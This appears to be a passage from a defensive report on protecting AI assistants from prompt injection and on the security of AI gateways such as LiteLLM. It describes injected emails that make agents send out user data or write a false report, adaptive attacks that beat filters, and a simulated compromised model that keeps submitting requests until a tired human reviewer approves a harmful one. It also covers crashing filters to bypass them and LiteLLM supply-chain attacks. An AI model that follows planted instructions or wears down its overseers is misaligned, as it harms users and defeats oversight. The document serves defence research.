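Ma and colleagues then attacked an assistant on 74 AgentDojo cases from the banking and Slack environments, all of which tried to send user data to an attacker. Attacks succeeded in 74.3% of cases without the layer and 68.9% with it. When the software restored values only for recipients named in the user's request, 63.5% succeeded. Both differences could be due to chance at this sample size. Ma and colleagues say that the layer does not defend against injection.

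In the banking cases with protected values, the layer did change what the attacker received, usually from an account number to a placeholder. The real values reached a tool in at most 8.3% of cases, while authorised restoration worked in 85% to 100%. Too few Slack cases involved protected values for a similar estimate.

Placeholders protect only the values that the software recognises. The best detector in the study missed 7.4% of identifiers in one set of documents, and missed some disguised values much more often. Text can also reveal a secret without containing a name or number. For example, a placeholder may hide a customer's name in a complaint, but the other details may still identify the customer to a neighbour. After the methods in the comparison had removed what they found from a sample of 102 items, a human reader could still infer the sensitive fact in roughly a quarter to a half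 of them.

### How strict does a rule have to be?

Aljumaily and colleagues compared rules of increasing strictness with defences that depend on the model. They wrote 13 tasks involving 12 tools, including email, databases and industrial controls. A separate program checked whether the attacker's goal had been achieved, regardless of what the defence reported.

Part of the study used real models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, which are small by current standards. Each defence faced 156 attacks per model, and the attacks did not adapt. Another part simulated a fully compromised model that obeyed every planted instruction and tried every variation in the researchers' library. The simulation's tools and rules were working code, but the model's behaviour was assumed. The table shows the attack success rates.

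| Defence | Measured, 1.5B model | Measured, 7B model | Simulated, compromised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% | 100% |
| List of permitted tools | 42% | 67% | 92% |
| Simple checks on arguments | 10% | 21% | 92% |
| Hardened checks on arguments | 9% | 22% | 62% |
| Permissions limited to the task | 1% | 8% | 23% |
| Marked outside text and a detector | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| Task permissions, marked text and a detector | 0% | 0% | 23% |

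A list of permitted tools did little in either part, for the same reason it fails in the ticket example. Checks on arguments worked much better against the real models. The measured attacks never varied how they wrote an address or a file path, so only the simulation showed a difference between simple and hardened checks. Of 33 variations that achieved an attacker's goal, the simple checks would have let 18 through and the hardened checks six. A gateway's rule on email recipients therefore depends on how well its code interprets the address.

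The strictest rules limited each permission to what the user's task required and restricted where confidential data could go. They let through 2 of the 156 attacks on the smaller model and 12 of the 156 on the larger one. All 14 occurred in one task, in which the assistant was supposed to write a pressure report but the attacker made it write a false one.

These rules didn't reduce the amount of useful work. The larger model completed 99% of ordinary tasks with or without them. The smaller model completed 71% with them and 50% without, because they blocked unauthorised actions that it would have taken by mistake. However, the test favoured the rules, because they used the same list of authorised actions as the program that judged the attacks. A company doesn't start with such a list. In the simulation, deleting a fifth of the rules at random more than doubled the average harm.

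Filters also did well in the measured results. No attack succeeded against the larger model when outside text was marked and a detector was running. An adaptive attacker would probably have done better, as in the tests of filters alone, but the study did not measure this with real models.

*OpenClaw PRISM* (Li, 2026) tested a combination of filters and rules on OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent that the MemGhost emails attacked. PRISM adds checks at ten points in the program that runs the agent, and a proxy that applies rules to tool calls. On 80 hand-written cases, the checks inside the program and a scanning model together blocked 54.5% of attacks. Adding the proxy raised this to 95.5% without increasing the false-positive rate of 13.9%.

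The design of the test explains most of this result, so it is weaker evidence for action rules than it looks. The proxy accounts for 18 extra blocked attacks out of 44, and the collection contained exactly 18 attacks that broke a rule on tools, for example by calling a forbidden one. The test confirms that the proxy enforces its rules, but it doesn't show how often a real attack would break one. Li calls the results preliminary and points out that someone has to keep the lists of permitted commands, paths and destinations up to date.

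### Weak benchmarks and a check that only looks like a rule

Bhagwatkar and colleagues, most of whom are affiliated with the software company ServiceNow, tested two checks placed between an assistant and its tools. One removes unnecessary private data from each tool call, and the other rewrites each tool result to leave out any suspected instructions. The researchers call these checks firewalls, but both are language models, so they are soft boundaries in Bargury's sense.

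On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the check on tool results cut the attack success rate from 57.7% to zero. The assistant completed 74% of ordinary tasks, down from 83%. The check on outgoing calls was less useful. On its own, it let 18% of attacks succeed. With both checks running, task completion fell to 58% because the assistant lost data it needed.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues took the zero as a sign that the benchmark was too easy, so they attacked the same check in three stages. In the last stage, a language model that knew about the defence revised each failed attack up to ten times. In the Slack environment, 30% of these attacks succeeded. A buyer who saw only the benchmark result could wrongly conclude that the check stops every attack.

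They also found errors in the benchmarks' scoring. In AgentDojo, some planted instructions overwrite information that the task needs, such as the amount on a bill, so the assistant fails even if it ignores the attacker. Correcting this and some overly rigid scoring raised an unprotected assistant's completion rate under attack from 61% to 72%. Agent Security Bench forces the attacker's tool into the assistant's selection and counts any use of it as a successful attack. When the assistant could choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from about 74% to 9% without any defence.

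Shi and colleagues also reported that Progent cut the attack success rate on Agent Security Bench from 70.3% to 3.9%, but most of the 70.3% probably comes from the forced selection. Their AgentDojo result is more informative. Using fixed attacks is also less of a problem when testing hard rules than when testing a filter, because a rule on recipients gives the same result however the attacker words the email. Progent has only part of this protection, since a language model writes its rules.

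### Which rules can a gateway enforce alone?

A gateway can enforce a rule by itself if the tool call contains all the information the rule needs. Progent is a direct test of this because Shi and colleagues built it both as a proxy and as a library that developers add to an assistant's code. When they used the proxy with OpenHands, an existing agent product, the attack success rate fell to around 1%. But the proxy cannot check tools that are built into an assistant and never send a request through it. Checking those tools requires the library, which developers can add with a few lines of code.

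| Rule | Can a gateway enforce it alone? | What else it may need |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | Yes | Nothing, if all tool calls pass through it |
| Fixed limits on arguments, such as a maximum refund | Yes | Nothing, if all tool calls pass through it |
| Fixed list of destinations | Partly | Control over images and links that a browser loads |
| Only the sender's own orders | No | The verified sender and the orders that belong to them |
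| Taint tracking for a whole session | Partly | A way to link the session's messages, and a label for each source |
| Taint tracking for each value | No | Labels from the tools and changes to how the assistant plans |
| Placeholders | Partly | A list of who may receive the real values |
| Human approval | Partly | The source of the request, so that the employee can judge it |

A gateway that handles all of a session's traffic could apply taint tracking to the whole session, treating it as untrusted once an outside document enters. Costa and colleagues tested something close to this, the basic assistant with rules, which stopped every attack but completed only about 42% of tasks. FIDES completed more tasks by tracking individual values, but its developers had to change the assistant itself.

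So a gateway can cap refunds and forbid tools for every assistant in a company, but it can't determine who an assistant is acting for or which document an email address came from. The appliance company's developers would do better to build their best rule, the one on lookups, into the lookup function, where it would still apply to calls that bypass the gateway.

### If employees approve everything

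Human approval seems to help with cases that fixed rules can't solve, because an employee can judge whether a customer really wants a message sent to a neighbour. But people can stop reading requests when they get too many, which Costa and colleagues call confirmation fatigue. They add that an attacker may also deceive the person who approves.

Aljumaily and colleagues simulated the problem with a reviewer who at first caught 90% of harmful requests but became less careful as requests accumulated. When approval was the only control, a compromised model carried out a severe action, such as changing an industrial setting, in every run. Even when the reviewer did not tire, the model succeeded in 92.6% of runs, because it could keep submitting requests until the reviewer missed a harmful one. Repeated attempts against a filter raise the odds of success in the same way.

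A company can respond by limiting the number of requests. In the simulation, refusing everything after the first request in a task cut the rate of severe actions from 100% to 17.3%, and a limit of two requests cut it to 37.4%. Strict rules blocked every severe action before a reviewer was involved. Approval was still useful for the less serious actions that the rules permitted. Asking for it after the assistant had read outside text reduced the average harm from 0.69 to 0.26 on a scale of ten.

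Even this arrangement produced 0.57 requests per ordinary task. At that rate, the appliance company would have to review 570 actions for every 1,000 honest tickets, which may be too many. Progent's figure of 6% is more encouraging, but it counts policy changes, not the tasks that someone has to review. The fatigue results all depend on assumptions about the reviewer. Aljumaily and colleagues did not test real employees, and the assumption that a reviewer catches 90% of harmful requests may be optimistic.

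### If the harmful action is a permitted one

The false pressure report shows a limit that stricter rules can't remove. The assistant had permission to write the report, and the rule could not check whether its contents were true. Similarly, a stranger could persuade the appliance company's assistant to promise a free dishwasher in an ordinary reply. The rules would allow this because the assistant would be looking up the stranger's own order and emailing the stranger's own address. Shi and colleagues say Progent is not meant to stop such attacks, or attacks that make an assistant recommend the attacker's product.

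The rules may still limit the damage. In the simulation, the compromised model got past the strictest rules in 23% of runs, but the average harm was only 0.69 out of ten because the actions still allowed were rated as minor. That score depends on how the researchers rated each tool, and they rated writing a file as three out of ten whatever the file contained. If engineers rely on the pressure report to decide whether to shut down a plant, a false report could do as much damage as a changed setting.

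A company can make some permitted actions safer by giving the model less to write. The appliance company's software could insert the delivery date from the database into a fixed reply, and it could require an employee to confirm any refund or replacement. Where the assistant has to write freely, the company still has to judge text. A filter may help here. In the tests with real models, adding marked text and a detector to the strictest rules stopped the remaining 14 attacks, but in the simulation the same addition did not change the 23%.

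## The gateway as a target

Filters and action rules at a gateway protect an assistant only while the company controls the gateway. Suppose the appliance company routes its support assistant and 19 other applications through one gateway. The gateway holds the company's keys for every model provider it uses, and perhaps the credentials for the customer database. It handles customers' emails and the assistant's replies as readable text, because its filters could not inspect them otherwise. The applications accept whatever it returns as genuine.

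An attacker who takes over the gateway can therefore steal the keys, read the traffic and switch off the checks. The attacker can also forge a tool call without deceiving the model, because model providers do not sign their tool calls. Airia's *Your AI Gateway Is a Skeleton Key* (2026) demonstrated such a forgery on the OpenClaw agent. A limit built into the lookup function would still apply to a forged call, provided the function gets the sender's identity from the mail system, not the gateway.

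The best-documented case is LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that gives applications a single interface to more than 100 model providers. The cloud security company Wiz estimates that about a third of cloud environments contain it. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* reports 97 million downloads a month, but the number of users is much smaller because automated systems install software repeatedly.

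### The malicious packages of March 2026

On 24 March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public site from which developers install Python software. The group probably got the publishing credential through Trivy, a security scanner. Five days earlier, it had taken over Trivy's release process and published a version that stole passwords and keys.

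LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in their build system, which tests and publishes each new version. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, say they believe a malicious copy of Trivy read the publishing credentials. They list the mistakes that made the theft possible: the build system did not specify which version of Trivy to use, all its steps shared one environment, and the credentials were stored there permanently.

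Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* treats this route as a working hypothesis. The build logs that its researchers sampled from 19 to 24 March all showed a clean version of Trivy, so a malicious copy would have had to arrive some other way, perhaps on a developer's computer. Whatever the route, the build job that ran Trivy had access to more than 230 secrets.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the packages were online for about 40 minutes, whereas Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* reports about three hours. LiteLLM still advises anyone who installed the software within about five hours of the first upload to check which version they received. A company checking its own systems is safer assuming the longer period.

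The first version ran its malicious code when a program loaded the gateway software. The second, published 13 minutes later, ran it whenever any Python program started on the machine. The code collected cloud credentials, login keys, database passwords and keys for model providers, then encrypted them and sent them to the attackers. A bug in the code made machines run out of memory, and engineers found the malware while tracing the crashes. Trend Micro thinks it could otherwise have run unnoticed for days or weeks.

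The malware reached machines that installed LiteLLM from PyPI, in some cases only because another program depended on it. The attack therefore exposed many computers that were not running a gateway. The malware did not reach customers who used LiteLLM's hosted service or its official Docker image, a packaged copy of the gateway.

Estimates of the damage appeared in August. InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) describes a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen files that the security company Hudson Rock obtained. Hudson Rock linked 118,829 records from build systems to 2,488 corporate domains and attributed them to the LiteLLM packages. Another company, CloudSEK, counted more than 2,500 organisations, but The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) notes that this figure measures potential exposure, not actual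 victims.

Most of that exposure probably did not come from LiteLLM. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) examined dated records for 2,188 organisations. The attackers had already collected data from 2,085 of them (95%) before the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared on 24 March. They therefore first obtained data through LiteLLM from at most 103 of these organisations, although they may have used it to collect more from some of the others. The earliest record dates from 18 minutes after the malicious Trivy release.

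OffSeq (2026) names the company Mercor AI as the campaign's first confirmed victim. For most of the listed organisations, however, nobody has shown that the attackers used the credentials they took.

### Flaws in the gateway software

The March attackers tampered with LiteLLM's distribution, so they did not need a flaw in the gateway itself. Researchers found several such flaws during 2026, and attackers exploited some of them.

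| Flaw | Who could exploit it | Effect | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection | Anyone with a gateway key | Run commands on the server | 1.83.7 |
| Authentication bypass (Wiz) | Anyone who could reach the gateway | Use tools the company had opened to all users | 1.84.0 |
| Code execution through custom guardrails (Wiz) | An administrator, or anyone if the default key still worked | Take full control of the gateway | 1.82.0 |
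| Missing permission check (Check Point) | Anyone with a user account | Gain administrator control and run code | 1.83.9 |
| Redirected requests (Check Point) | Anyone with a user account | Capture keys for model providers | 1.83.9 |

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the command injection flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 8 June. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026), an attacker could exploit the flaw without a gateway key by combining it with another flaw in a web framework that LiteLLM uses. No details of the attacks were public.

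Wiz published its findings in September. In *Off Guard*, Shriki (2026) explains that the authentication bypass affected the part of LiteLLM that connects assistants to tools through MCP. If one of the tools open to all users could query a database, a stranger could query it too. The code execution flaw was in custom guardrails, a protective feature that let administrators add their own checks as Python code. The server ran that code without adequate restrictions.

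The bypass did not give a stranger the administrator rights that the second flaw required, but many companies had not secured administrator access. In February, Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM installations exposed to the internet, and 294 of them (9.6%) accepted the default administrator key or needed no key. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026) adds that 191 of the 294 had no authentication. On those running a version older than 1.82.0, a stranger could have taken over the gateway with one request.

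The 9.6% applies only to gateways exposed to the internet, and a careful company would keep its gateway on an internal network. Some of the 294 may also have been test systems with nothing worth stealing. The figure is still a warning about default settings, because software updates don't replace a default key that a company has left in place.

LiteLLM fixed the code execution flaw in February and the bypass in April. On 7 July, about ten weeks after the second fix and a day before the bypass was listed in the public vulnerability catalogue, Wiz saw an attacker exploit it on its honeypots. CISA added the bypass to its list of exploited flaws on 2 September. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the honeypots also recorded credential theft, cryptocurrency mining and prompt injection. This is direct evidence that attackers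 look for gateways, but honeypots don't measure how many companies they have broken into.

The timing also shows a difficulty with open-source security fixes, because anyone can read a published fix and work out what was wrong with the old version. LiteLLM argues that AI agents speed this up, and in November it opened a private registry that distributes fixes for the most severe flaws before the company publishes them.

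Check Point, another security company, published the two flaws it had found on 13 October. The first allowed a user with read-only access to reach administrative functions, read files on the server and replace an administrator's credentials. The second let any user redirect the gateway's requests, and the keys they carried, to another server. ITPro calls both flaws critical, but TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* gives their severity scores as 8.7 (high) and 5.3 (medium) out of 10.

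LiteLLM knew about both flaws before they made headlines in October. In April, *Security Update* (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) disclosed the first flaw and reported that version 1.83.0 fixed it. Later that month, Dholakia and Jaffer recommended version 1.83.10. Check Point names the earlier 1.83.9 as safe from both flaws, so a company that followed the April advice already had the fixes by October.

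### What attackers found in the logs

Eight days after Check Point's publication, LiteLLM's own release system built, signed and published a third malicious version. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that this version was available on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes. Official Docker images, which had been safe in March, contained it for just over two and a half hours. The malware did not reach enterprise customers who used LiteLLM's private releases.

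In its first account, LiteLLM said it believed that attackers had entered an internet-facing LiteLLM gateway used by its own staff. The gateway's logs contained engineers' access tokens for GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code, because Anthropic's Claude Code sometimes includes these tokens in its responses. The attackers then used one engineer's account to start the malicious release, a second to approve it and a third to delete the records. Two days later, LiteLLM published a corrected account, saying that parts of the first were inaccurate or incomplete, so the details of this route are less certain than the release itself.

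In March, LiteLLM had already found a different leak into its logs. When a customer's custom guardrail returned the whole request, the gateway could write the request's API keys to its logs, where administrators and users of connected monitoring systems could read them. Both cases complicate the advice to log an assistant's full inputs and outputs, because the gateway has to remove any credentials first.

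About four and a half hours after data left the victims' systems, Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials and checking whether they gave access to AI models. Wiz connects this with LLMjacking. The attacker could profit from the gateway without hijacking anyone's assistant.

### How far one product's record goes

LiteLLM's poor recent security record does not show how secure AI gateways are in general. LiteLLM is popular and its code is public, so researchers and attackers both have good reason to examine it. Airia, which sells a competing product, cites 14 catalogued LiteLLM vulnerabilities between April 2024 and March 2026 as a reason to buy from a commercial vendor. But a product that outsiders cannot inspect could have as many flaws with far fewer of them publicly listed.

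The malicious packages did not affect LiteLLM's hosted service or private releases, which is some evidence that more controlled distribution helps. It is little evidence about flaws in other vendors' gateways. Buying from a security company does not guarantee safety either. Daily Security Review's *LiteLLM CVE-2026-42271 Added to CISA KEV* (2026) reports that on the day CISA listed the LiteLLM flaw, it also listed an authentication bypass in Check Point's Security Gateway. That product is a network gateway, not an AI gateway, so the comparison is loose. A buyer would need a test of the particular commercial or cloud-hosted gateway to know whether it is safer.

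The flaws are ordinary. Christopher Jess of the security company Black Duck told Infosecurity Magazine that Check Point's findings were "familiar application security failures". LiteLLM fixed an SQL injection flaw in the code that checks gateway keys. Engineers can permanently fix such errors, unlike prompt injection. But customers still have to install the fix, and the July attack on Wiz's honeypots would have worked on any exposed gateway that was ten weeks behind on updates.

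A company that avoids a gateway has to store its keys somewhere else. Developers often put them in each application or build system, where attackers can steal them. SOCRadar found OpenAI keys from 157 organisations among the records stolen from build systems in March 2026.

Suppose 20 applications each hold one key, and each has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance that at least one key leaks is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%, and the company loses an average of 0.4 keys a year. If one gateway holds all 20 keys and has the same 2% chance of a leak, the average loss is still 0.4 keys a year, but a leak exposes all 20 at once, perhaps with months of logs.

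On these assumptions, moving the keys to a gateway reduces the average loss only if the gateway is safer than a typical application. It could be, because a security team can watch one server more closely than 20, but attackers also have more to gain from breaking into it. The company can limit the damage by giving each key a spending cap, keeping the gateway off the public internet and storing the database credentials elsewhere.

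### When the gateway fails

A gateway can also fail without an attacker. The company has to decide in advance whether requests will then stop until someone repairs the gateway (failing closed) or continue without the checks (failing open).

The first choice is whether to block requests or let them through when an individual filter fails. LiteLLM, like TrueFoundry's gateway, can let them through. LiteLLM's *v1.83.3-stable* release notes present this as an alternative to blocking them. With this setting, an attacker who can overload the filter, or send text that makes it crash, no longer has to write an email that deceives it.

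When the whole gateway stops, the applications behind it normally stop too. LiteLLM describes outages in April 2026 that began when a gateway's database became unreachable. The gateway froze, typically for 30 to 120 seconds, and the hosting software treated it as failed and restarted it. In September, a memory fault repeatedly crashed one customer's gateways over three days, and thousands of requests failed.

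Applications could call the model provider directly when the gateway fails, but only if they kept their own keys. That would bring back the scattered keys the gateway was supposed to replace, and an attacker could then avoid all the gateway's checks by crashing it.

The appliance company does not have to make the same choice for every action. While the injection filter is down, the assistant could keep drafting replies and hold them for an employee to send. If the gateway can't apply its rule on email recipients, it should block the email, since a late reply about a dishwasher does much less harm than sending other customers' records to a stranger.
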